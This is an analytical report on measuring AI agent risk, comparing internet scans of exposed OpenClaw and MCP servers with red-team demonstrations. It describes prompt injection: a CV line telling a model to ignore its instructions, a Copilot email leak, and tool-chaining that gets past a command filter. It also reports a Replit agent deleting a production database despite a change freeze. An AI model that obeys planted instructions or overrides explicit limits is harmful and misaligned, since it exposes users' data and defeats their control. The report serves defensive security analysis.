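# Deployment Censuses and Red-Team Demonstrations as Evidence about AI Agent Risk

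## What a claim about agent risk has to establish

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and uses tools, such as running code or sending mail, to carry out a task. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent observes the current state, reasons about its objective, selects an action, and uses the result in its next decision. An agent's mistake can change a file or send a message before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has no effect beyond the text it produces unless a person acts on it.

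How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on its configuration, meaning the tools, permissions, credentials, network exposure and approval rules that determine what it can do. One office might use a model to draft calendar replies for a person to approve, while another might give the same model the company's payment credentials and require no approval. A claim about the risk of "agents" is therefore always about some population of configurations, even if its author doesn't name one.

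Claims about agent risk rest mainly on two kinds of evidence. In a deployment census, researchers try to count or measure a whole population of deployed agents or their components, or a stated part of it. They do this by scanning the internet, working through public registries, or using telemetry, the records of use that a provider or operator collects while agents run. In a red-team demonstration, researchers deliberately try to make an agent fail and report a failure as evidence that it is possible.

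Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) is a short example of a census. Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for the control pages of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to email, calendars and smart-home services. On 31 January 2026 it found 21,639 instances reachable from the public internet, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. An example of a demonstration is the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers published in June 2025. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a crafted email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious.

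### Prompt injection and MCP servers

The Copilot attack was a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

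Database software once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers can close by passing data in a form that the database never treats as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete fix. Without one, the damage from an attack depends on the model's tools, and at worst the attacker can do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The agent's software passes the server's tool descriptions to the model, the model picks a tool, and the software runs the call. Some servers run on the user's computer and others are reached over a network. In *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the public MCP registry, Kraishan (2026) points out that a server's code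 runs with access to the user's credentials, files and network, while the registry has little of the vetting found in older software registries.

### Possible, common, harmful

People who argue about agent risk often fail to distinguish three claims: that a failure is possible, that it is common, and that it will cause a given amount of harm.

Possibility is the easiest claim to establish. One reproducible case is enough, and it isn't refuted by other agents behaving well, however many there are. The Copilot demonstration showed that the attack could work on that product as it was at the time.

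A claim that a failure is common needs a denominator, which is the number of agents, sessions or actions among which events are counted. Dividing by it gives a base rate, which is how common a condition or event is in the population that the claim is about. The OpenClaw figure of 21,639 exposed instances has no denominator. Censys notes that many operators reportedly reach their assistants through a tunnelling service that keeps the assistants off the public internet, and that no authoritative figure exists for how many do. The exposed instances might therefore be most of the OpenClaw installations of that week or a modest part of them. Red-team results have the same ambiguity, because the meaning of an attack success rate depends heavily on whether successful attacks are divided by attempts, sessions or test cases.

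Showing harm is a further step. Kumar and colleagues separate realized harm, a consequence that a real party suffered, from failures shown only in a test. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions to leave things alone. The registry records this as realized harm because somebody lost data. It lists the Copilot attack as demonstrated only, because no one documented harm to a customer, even though the paper describing the attack had "real-world" in its title.

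### The chain from exposure to harm

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the US standards agency's manual for federal bodies, splits the probability into two estimates. An assessor estimates how likely a threatening event is to begin within a set period, then how likely it is to do damage once it has begun. Conditions in the system can raise or lower the second estimate. For instance, a computer with no network connection is less open to attack over a network.

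For agents it helps to write those prior conditions as a separate link. An exposure is a condition that would let a failure happen, such as a missing password; it is not itself a failure. The expected harm per deployment over a stated period is then

$$R = P(E)\times P(T\mid E)\times P(F\mid E,T)\times S$$

where the vertical bar reads "given". $P(E)$ is the share of deployments with the exposure. $P(T\mid E)$ is the chance that a trigger reaches an exposed deployment during the period, whether an attacker or an ordinary hazard such as a garbled instruction. $P(F\mid E,T)$ is the chance that the agent then fails, and $S$ is the average harm when it does. An agent that meets many triggers in a year needs an expected number of triggers in place of the second term, and NIST makes the same allowance for events that are almost certain to occur.

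Other published formulas divide the chain differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks per year by the probability that an attack completes every stage and by the harm per success. It starts from attacks, so it has no separate term for the share of deployments exposed. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) multiplies threat frequency by reachability, exploitability, severity and a factor for how far damage spreads, then divides by the strength of the controls. *MATRA* (2026), a risk model tried out on OpenClaw, rates likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high. All three still require someone to estimate how often triggers arrive.

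| Link | Census | Red-team demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deployments exposed | Measures it, for the part of the population in view | Takes it as given: testers choose or build an exposed target |
| Chance of a trigger | Usually no measurement | Takes it as certain: testers supply the trigger |
| Chance of failure, given the trigger | No measurement, unless researchers also test what they count | Measures it, for the attacks, models and configurations tried |
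| Severity | Partial: tools and credentials within reach | Partial: what the testers managed to reach |

Red teams measure the failure link best, but even there a measured rate applies only to the configuration tested. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages containing planted instructions. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structural markup, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Obeying the planted text may also be only one stage of an attack. To steal data, an attacker must also get the text in front of the agent and get the data out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore calculates an attack's probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, each conditional on the stages before it.

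For many kinds of failure, no estimate of this link exists. Baek and colleagues warn against confusing the threats researchers have named with the threats they have tested. In the 22 red-teaming studies they examined closely, the evidence concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. Long-running tasks and large groups of agents received much less attention.

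Multiplying the links also requires that all four describe the same failure in the same population. An open network port exposes an agent to strangers who connect to it. Exposure to prompt injection depends instead on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent reads untrusted instructions, has access to sensitive data, and can send data out. An internet scan can find the open port but may not show anything about the trifecta. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, excludes locally run servers and prompt injection through documents because each requires a different model of the attacker. Multiplying its exposure figures by a success rate from a prompt-injection test would therefore be invalid.

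### The missing trigger rate

The expected loss depends heavily on the second link, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 agents have an exposure, that one trigger in ten causes a failure, and that each failure costs $20,000. If a trigger reaches one exposed agent in ten each year, the expected annual loss is $1 million, from 50 failures. If a trigger reaches one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $1,000. Even a perfect census and a perfect red-team test would not narrow this thousandfold range, because neither measures how often triggers reach exposed agents.

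When analysts don't know how likely an attack is, they often use a substitute. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, proposed in its OpenClaw investigation using the maturity of an attack technique as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't estimate how many agents will encounter the attack in a year.

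Only partial direct measurements exist. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and checked the matches, which left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The search would miss injections in unfamiliar wording, so the true density is probably higher. But many injections were hardly attacks. In a wider dataset of 15,387 injections, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and about 3,000 to identify AI bots. SecurityWeek reports that Google threat analysts ran a similar search of archived web pages and found pranks, search-engine manipulation and helpful guidance for AI systems alongside some malicious attacks. Turning page counts into a trigger rate would also require knowing which pages agents read and how often. An agent that sorts strangers' emails faces quite different odds from one that consults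 a software manual.

Decoys provide another kind of evidence. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) put a honeypot online, a server that imitated AI services and ran nothing that visitors sent it. In eight weeks between May and July 2026, it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of this was background noise, as 71% of the addresses sent a single request and a substantial share belonged to known scanning services. But three sources sent 601 requests carrying a program built to steal cloud credentials, and aimed it at a feature that launches MCP servers on request. That comes close to a count of triggers for one decoy over one summer. Hammouchi and Lenzini make no claim about the wider population, and a single decoy could not support one.

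Hazards that arise without a hostile actor are even harder to count, because decoys don't attract them. *MATRA* gives each of these hazards, such as model hallucination, its own likelihood, but an analyst still has to find the number. The registry of Kumar and colleagues holds 92 records of failures that no adversary triggered, including the Replit deletion, and 87 of them involved realized harm. These figures cover only what people reported, and they can't be turned into a rate without the number of agent sessions.

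### Two complaints

Kraishan motivates censuses with a complaint about demonstrations, which have driven the security discussion around MCP. They have shown that several attacks are feasible in the laboratory, but they cannot show how common the underlying weaknesses are among the servers people install. Defenders therefore have no way to know whether a new attack threatens many servers or a handful, which leaves them unable to set priorities.

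This is right about prevalence, and it matters most where configurations vary, as they do across thousands of community-built servers. A demonstration is much better evidence of exposure when one vendor runs the product centrally with much the same settings for every customer, because the tested configuration is then close to everyone's.

The complaint against censuses is that counting exposures does not show that anyone can be harmed through them. Most of the OpenClaw pages that Censys found required a token before a visitor could do anything. Kraishan concedes that the census's scanner, which matches patterns in source code, cannot establish whether an attacker could reach or exploit what it flags. Evidence from ordinary software supports the worry. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviews 246 tools that look for security flaws in code without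 running it, and concludes that the vulnerabilities they detect are rarely exploitable. The review covers publications up to the end of 2024 and is not about agents, so it applies to MCP servers only by analogy.

A scanner can also be wrong, and its errors are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. When Kraishan checked 42 of the scanner's warnings about command injection (outside text that ends up running as a system command) by hand, 7 were real, a precision of 0.17. Recall is the share of real cases that the scanner flags. It is much harder to measure because it requires a list of all the real cases, and *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an automated analysis of MCP tools across the internet, notes the lack of such a list. That study confirms some of its findings by attacking the servers in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and estimates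 precision from a manually checked sample of 100 servers. It still presents its full counts as signals of risk, not as estimates of prevalence.

Exposure counts are still useful as an upper bound on how many agents can fail. NIST observes that an organization without a database system cannot suffer SQL injection. Similarly, the number of agents that can fail through a given exposure is no larger than the number that have it, whatever attackers do, provided the census has missed few of them. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can use this upper bound when nobody knows the trigger rate.

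## Internet scans for exposed agents and tool servers

Anyone can send a message to an agent or MCP server that accepts connections from the public internet and read the reply. A scan does this for millions of addresses. It doesn't need the owners' cooperation, and it reaches machines that aren't listed in any registry. Attackers can scan too, so a census based on scans covers roughly the deployments that a stranger could find.

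### How a scan works

The scanner first sends a connection request to each address. IPv4, the older and still common numbering system, has about four billion addresses, and *Exposed by Design* cites 2013 work in which a program called ZMap could scan all of them in under an hour. That time is for a single port, one of the 65,536 numbered channels on which a machine can listen. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that a full general scan by Bitsight, a security-ratings company, is slow because it checks hundreds of ports on each address. Bitsight's special daily probe of port 18789, OpenClaw's default, covered the whole internet in a few hours, but it could not find an assistant whose owner had moved it to another port.

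An open port shows only that some program is listening. Scanners identify the program by its fingerprint, a feature of the reply that is unique to that software. Censys searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page. SecurityScorecard, a ratings company, matched the small icon that browsers display beside the title and also searched certificates and domain records, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a critique of the company's findings.

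MCP servers have no standard port or home page, so researchers identify them by sending the message that opens every MCP session and checking that the reply has the right structure. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two engines that store scan results and found 28,715 candidates whose records contained traces of MCP. Only 7,973 gave a valid reply to the opening message. Two researchers then checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server. The list therefore contains few false positives, but the check could not measure how many real servers the search engines had missed.

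The next step is to remove duplicates. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of address and port as one server, but many repeats remained. When they examined 1,118 servers that let new clients register automatically, they discarded 387 as redundant because the same service appeared under several names or addresses or ran in several copies. If the other servers on the list are similar, the count of 7,973 is well above the number of separate services.

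Finally, the scanner tests for weaknesses. It can request a server's list of tools without credentials and check whether the server returns it. Known flaws are harder to test for because exploiting one on someone else's machine is usually illegal, so scanners tend to compare the software's version number with a list of vulnerable releases.

The share of servers found to be running vulnerable versions also depends on which servers are counted. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from Censys data that 76.1% of servers running n8n, a workflow tool for connecting agents to other services, use a release with at least one critical vulnerability. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) uses the same data but reports about 77,000 vulnerable servers out of nearly 114,000, or 68%. Both figures are correct,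 because the higher one excludes the roughly one in nine servers that don't report a version.

### The OpenClaw counts

OpenClaw's first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys detected two panels on the public internet, and by 25 January a researcher had found hundreds. At least some of these early panels let an outsider take over the agent. MITRE describes how the researcher read the credentials of connected applications from the assistant's configuration file, then instructed the agent through its chat window and gained full administrator rights inside its container, the sealed-off part of the machine where it ran.

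The count of 21,639 for 31 January comes from Censys, which published its query. The query matches pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the project's two earlier names. The project was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January, and Cruz saw the first panels under the new name that same day. The query can't have missed many of these panels on 31 January, but it would have missed more and more as people updated.

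Cruz reports a total of more than 30,000 distinct instances across 13 daily scans between 27 January and 8 February. An assistant that someone tried for an afternoon counts the same as one that ran throughout, so the total is higher than the number online on any single day.

SecurityScorecard published its first figures on 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning, with the number still growing. The company put its results on a public dashboard that updated every 15 minutes, which helps explain why reports from the same week disagree.

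Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, notes that the new total was far above counts from earlier the same day and takes this as a sign of alarming growth. But owners probably didn't put some 95,000 new assistants online in a day, when Cruz had needed 13 days to accumulate 30,000. It is more likely that the scanner changed what it counted, perhaps by using broader fingerprints or keeping a running total, but the coverage doesn't explain the jump.

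The two counts for late March differ by a factor of eight, although both drew on Censys data. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks gave the higher one in an interview with VentureBeat on 24 March. He ran a live search, read out "almost half a million" instances, and recalled 230,000 from the week before, but he gave no query. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports the lower count, 63,070, and includes the full query. The search covered four ports and kept only services that Censys had labelled as OpenClaw and had seen alive since 30 March. All but 65 of the results were on the default port.

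Outsiders can't reproduce the half-million figure, so they can't tell whether it included old records, repeated listings or pages that merely mentioned OpenClaw. The lower figure is much better documented, but it is an undercount because it covers only four ports.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Instances matching two page titles | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances across 13 days, one port | Cruz |
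| 9 February | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | Instances, undefined | Constantinescu |
| 24 March | About 500,000 | Instances, query unpublished | VentureBeat |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Live services on four ports | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Exposed control panels | Pogorelec |
| October (report) | Over 54,000 | Exposed control panels | Sabin |

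CyberDesserts compares its figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks because owners responded to the warnings. Some owners surely did respond, but it isn't clear that exposure peaked in February. The two figures come from different companies' scanners, and Censys' own figures rose from 21,639 in January to 85,478 in April before falling to about 54,000.

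The undocumented figure of 500,000 has been repeated more widely than the documented one. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify agents, gives it as an estimate of internet-facing instances. It also gives a count of more than 30,000 instances with security risks, which it dates to the same period. That count matches Bitsight's total, which was six weeks older and included every exposed instance Bitsight found, whether or not it had a further weakness. In the news coverage, Çelebi (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's 28,663 exposed addresses as more than 28,000 systems that hackers had compromised. SecurityScorecard had linked only 549 instances to earlier breaches.

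Growth rates are often more reliable than counts, provided that one organization uses the same method throughout. A preview of Censys' annual report gave about 183,000 addresses running AI-related software in October 2025 and 294,000 nine months later. The final report lowered these counts by about a tenth, to 164,088 and 267,915, but growth was just over 60% in both versions.

### How many were open to takeover

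SecurityScorecard's scan also produced the claim that 63% of OpenClaw deployments were vulnerable. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports it alongside 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run commands on the machine. The two numbers don't fit together:

$$\frac{12{,}812}{40{,}214}\approx 32\%\qquad\qquad \frac{12{,}812}{28{,}663}\approx 45\%$$

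12,812 is 63% of about 20,300 instances, a total that none of the coverage mentions. That total could be the number of instances whose version the scanner could read, as in the n8n case. Or the 63% might cover a broader set of weaknesses than takeover. Either way, Çelebi's claim that 63% of deployments were open to remote code execution does not follow from the counts.

SecurityScorecard's own page gives a different share of vulnerable instances, 35.4%. This matches the later figures in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, which reports 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses. Dividing instances by addresses overstates the share if one address can hold several instances, as in the first scan. The critique of the findings suggests a share of 78%. It notes that this proportion of instances still carried one of the project's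 earlier names, and argues that such versions predate the patches for all the known flaws.

For the 9 February scan, the vulnerable share could be 32%, 45%, 63% or 78%, depending on the definition and the denominator. The 32% is the easiest to defend because its numerator and denominator both count instances. But it is a share of instances that the company flagged, and at least one of the three flaws behind the warnings works only if the victim clicks on a crafted link, an attack for which being reachable from the internet is neither necessary nor sufficient.

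Sources also disagree about OpenClaw's default settings. Constantinescu writes that the assistant accepts outside connections unless its owner restricts it. According to the critique, this is true of one packaged installation, for the container system Docker, but the ordinary installation accepts only local connections and won't start with outside access unless the owner has set a password or token. Cruz found that the token could be the single letter "a". A scan records such an instance as protected, because a researcher who obeys the law won't try to guess the token.

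### Two studies of live MCP servers

MCP servers make it easier to see what an authentication figure means, because two teams measured them in the same year and published detailed counts. Zhou and colleagues reported in May 2026 that 40.55% of the 7,973 servers they measured offered tools without requiring authentication. *Exposed by Design*, published that August, reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, a standard that lets users log in and grant a program limited access to their accounts.

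These percentages may look like two measurements of one problem that got worse over the summer. In fact they answer different questions. A server without OAuth may still demand a fixed password or key. Both studies contain enough detail to work out the other's figure:

| | Zhou and colleagues | *Exposed by Design* |
|---|---|---|
| No credential of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (41%) | 106 of 464 (23%) |
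| No OAuth, though perhaps a key | 5,545 of 7,973 (70%) | 380 of 414 (92%) |

The study with the more alarming headline found a smaller share of open servers than the other study. Its discussion section still refers to a "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers", even though its results table includes a warning against misreading the figure this way.

Differences in selection probably explain part of the gap in the second row. In the later study, Nicolás Padilla looked for candidates in eleven places, including code repositories, package registries and certificate records. He confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange, and he excluded from testing any that returned an authentication error. The earlier team kept servers that required credentials. Servers protected by OAuth often return an authentication error to clients without credentials, so Padilla's procedure removed many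 of the servers that would have lowered the 91.8%. He acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ from the audited ones and that he can't estimate by how much.

Neither study shows how serious the risk from open servers is. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers they found. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anybody could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers do not say how many servers they examined, so the share with real data is unknown.

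The same team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The researchers had started with 2,428 OAuth servers and removed duplicates, servers that didn't allow automatic registration, and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. The best-defended servers were therefore among the most likely to be excluded, and the 100% flaw rate applies only to the servers tested.

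Besides testing authentication, Padilla sent attack inputs to the servers that admitted him. After he checked the serious findings by hand, 68 reportable vulnerabilities remained. One server let a visitor alter its database query, and another could be made to contact the internal service that issues its cloud credentials. He also counted 687 tools that run system commands without requiring a credential. One carelessly built server can offer dozens of them, so 687 is not the number of dangerous servers.

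### Turnover

Padilla ran four scans in July 2026. On 21 July he confirmed 464 MCP servers, and three days later 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers. He attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews on hosting platforms, automated test runs and programs on developers' laptops.

Much of this is plausible, but the other scans suggest that the measurement was unstable. Confirmed servers rose from 140 on 18 July to 464 on 21 July, then fell to 296. The list of candidates grew by only 13% between 18 and 21 July. A real population is unlikely to triple and then shrink by a third within a week. The scanner must have been better at confirming servers on some days than on others, in which case some of the 193 were still online and it missed them. Probing the missing servers again a few hours later would have helped show whether they had gone offline or the scanner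 had missed them.

Servers come and go, which affects any count of them. Padilla confirmed 640 different servers across the four scans, but never more than 464 in a single scan. A single day's scan is also more likely to catch a server that runs for months than one that runs for an hour, a mild form of survivorship bias. If long-lived servers are more dangerous, a single scan overstates the danger of the average server ever deployed, though it describes quite well what an attacker would find that day. *Exposed by Design* offers some support for the idea that more dangerous servers last longer. Of the 41 servers with the most severe rating on 21 July, only 9 (22%) had gone by the next scan.

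### What scans miss and wrongly include

Estimates of the number of internet-facing MCP servers vary even more than the OpenClaw counts. A Censys search in May 2026 returned about 21,000 endpoints, while the earlier of the two studies confirmed 7,973 servers and the later one confirmed 640. The counts differ partly because some confirmation methods were stricter and partly because the researchers looked in different places.

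All three figures exclude servers that run on the user's own computer and accept no outside connections. Padilla thinks these may be the majority of all MCP servers. Canale and Soulis, who work on detecting agents, cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. An internet scan would miss nearly all of those servers. It also can't detect an agent behind a company firewall, even one that reads outside email and could receive a prompt injection that way.

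CyberDesserts points out that closing the port removes an OpenClaw assistant from a scan's count but changes neither the assistant's permissions nor the other software on the machine. The owner becomes safer only against strangers who connect directly. Thousands of the hosts in CyberDesserts' March search also ran database services.

Scans also pick up systems that nobody uses, some of which are decoys. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) logs visits to an imitation OpenClaw login page, which a scan based on page titles might well count as an assistant. On 28 May it recorded two probes from a single address. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation both scans for software and runs decoys. According to its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), it recently began daily scans for 15 programs that use agents to break into computers. Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed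 AI Hacking Tool Instances*, puts the number visible at about 4,200. An exposed instance of one of these programs is mainly a sign that someone has installed an attack tool. It does not show how often anyone uses the tool or against whom.

Other entries are abandoned machines. For four older business products unrelated to agents, Censys found that the share of servers on the oldest versions had barely moved in more than two years, which suggests that their owners had forgotten them. An agent census should not drop such machines as harmless. In his VentureBeat interview, Maor described companies that try an agent, lose interest and leave it running with its credentials intact. A forgotten assistant with a working email password is a real exposure that nobody is watching, but from outside it can look identical to a harmless test server with no data.

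### Detecting agents on company computers

Companies can look for agents inside their own systems. *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (Ullrich, February 2026) pointed administrators to scripts that search for the assistant on their machines. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes how the company's security software detects when a computer looks up the address openclaw.ai. Both methods work for a named product but are less useful for finding an agent that an employee wrote in a few dozen lines of code.

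Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, address the harder problem of detecting agents on Windows computers. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI, and that no rule based only on processes and connections can tell the two apart. For example, a rule that flags programs that hold a connection to a remote service and also run system commands would flag ordinary software installers too.

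Canale and Soulis's detector therefore tries to identify the service a program is talking to. It compares connections with a list of 184 entries for AI services and combines the result with other traces, such as configuration files, installed software and Windows' record of what has run. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Two simple behavioural rules wrongly flagged every harmless workload, while the new detector flagged none of them and found each agent in most runs.

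The detector's main weakness was timing. Many AI services share their network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to rely on Windows' temporary record of recent name lookups, which lasts one to five minutes. It caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan out of three, so a census based on a single scan would miss about two-thirds of agents like this one. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would find such an agent with probability $1-(2/3)^8$, or about 96%, but an agent that runs on a fixed schedule could fall between the scans every time. The detector also misses agents that run very briefly, agents inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, and agents that reach their model through an unlisted relay.

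The test used only 12 artificial agents on one machine, so its results can't provide a correction factor for real companies. The method covers some of the agents that internet scans miss, those on managed Windows computers whose owners agree to install a detector, but not agents on personal devices or in the cloud. Counts from commercial detectors are also a poor guide to the number of agents, because they include much besides agents. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike's sensors detect around 160 million instances of AI applications on its customers' machines, including ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT.

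## Censuses of tool registries and configuration files

Researchers can study many of the MCP servers that internet scans miss, because developers list them in registries and publish their code on GitHub. The code can reveal weaknesses that a network probe would not detect, such as forwarding users' credentials to another service. But publication doesn't show that anyone runs the code.

### The census of the MCP registry

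In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded every entry in the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. The registry describes each server and lists where to get it, but doesn't hold the code. Of the listed servers, 17,190 linked to a usable GitHub address, but the project no longer existed for 2,548 of them, and a few hundred others yielded no code. That left 14,353 servers to scan, or 66.3% of the registry. Kraishan excluded the rest from every percentage instead of assuming they were safe.

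The scanner searched up to 40 files per project for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. It raised 4,719 warnings on 2,183 servers. To measure its precision, Kraishan checked 42 warnings by hand in each class except tool poisoning, which had produced none. Kraishan also labelled 120 files without warnings, for a total of 414 hand-labelled items.

| Class of weakness | Severity | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
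|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | High | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Token passthrough (the server forwards a caller's credential) | High | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Command or code injection | High | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning (a tool's description hides instructions to the model) | High | 0% | – | – |
| Unvalidated fetch (the server opens any web address it receives) | Medium | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
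| Insecure handling of secrets | Medium | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Ambient authority (broader permissions than the task needs) | Medium | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Unpinned dependency (no fixed version of outside code) | Low | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |

The corrected share is the observed share multiplied by the measured precision:

$$\text{corrected share}=\frac{\text{servers flagged}}{\text{servers scanned}}\times\text{precision}$$

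Unauthenticated exposure means code that accepts connections from any network address, switches authentication off, or lets any website send requests. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers for it, and 30 of the 42 warnings that Kraishan checked were real:

$$\frac{1{,}373}{14{,}353}\times\frac{30}{42}\approx 9.57\%\times 0.71\approx 6.8\%$$

Allowing for uncertainty in both fractions, the range is 5.4% to 7.9%.

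Command injection warnings have the lowest precision because the scanner reads code as text and doesn't follow data through a program. It can flag a line that builds a system command from a variable, but that line is dangerous only if an outsider can control the variable. Code elsewhere may prevent this by fixing the value or checking it against a list. An unpinned dependency is much easier to confirm because the missing version number is visible on a single line, and 39 of the 42 warnings about unpinned dependencies were correct.

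Before correction, 11.14% of scanned servers had at least one high-severity warning. Kraishan's corrected estimate is roughly 7.6%, the sum of the corrected shares for unauthenticated exposure, token passthrough and command injection. Adding them is reasonable because only about 2% of servers had warnings in more than one class. Most of the drop comes from exposure, whose share falls by 2.7 percentage points. The correction removes five-sixths of the command injection cases, but that share falls by only 0.9 points because there were few cases.

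### What the correction leaves out

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for weaknesses that the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds. The true rates may be much higher, partly because the precision applies to single warnings, while the observed share counts servers. A server with three warnings of one class has the weakness if any of the three is real, which is more likely than a single warning being real.

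The scanner's misses matter more. Two of the 120 files without warnings had a real problem, token passthrough in both cases. That is a miss rate of 1.7% per file, which Kraishan calls small, but the average project contributed 19 files. If the 120 files were typical of the roughly 244,000 that raised no warning, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the warnings it raised. Two cases are far too few to make that estimate reliable, and the 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.5% to 5.9%. Still, the corrected figure of 0.54% for token passthrough could be much too low.

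The tool poisoning result also needs a different denominator. Kraishan found no cases among 14,353 servers and puts the upper limit on prevalence at 0.027%. But the scanner looks for poisoning only in tool descriptions, which it recovered from just 4,238 projects. With that denominator, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. Open poisoning of the kind researchers have demonstrated is still rare in the registry, though the scanner's patterns would miss a disguised instruction.

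*Agent Smith in Action* shows how much results depend on the scanner. The researchers ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported problem in a sandbox. The confirmed share ranged from none of 2 reports to 124 of 150 (83%). The scanner with the most reports, 191, had only 70 confirmed. Differences between published vulnerability rates might therefore reflect the scanners' precision more than the servers' security.

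The most precise scanner, which the researchers had built themselves, still missed 43 confirmed problems that another scanner found. Removing its filters lowered its precision from 83% to 32% but revealed 44 more real problems.

Their scanner also looked for weaknesses that arise only when an agent combines tools. For example, a server might have one tool that runs system commands but rejects any containing the word for deleting files, and another that writes files. An attacker could use the second tool to save a script containing the forbidden command, then use the first to run it. The researchers confirmed 19 such chains on nine of the 100 servers. Kraishan's patterns check individual pieces of code, so they would generally miss these combinations.

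### Changes between versions

The registry keeps old version records, so Kraishan could also measure how listings change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had a change in description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, which altered the meaning or destination of a listing without changing its identifiers.

Most silent changes were probably harmless, since any rewording of a server's description counts as one, and 36.4% of these servers had reworded theirs. A more serious change affected 370 servers (4.2%), which kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. An agent already using one of these servers could start sending its requests to another machine without its user being told. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish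 a migration from a takeover.

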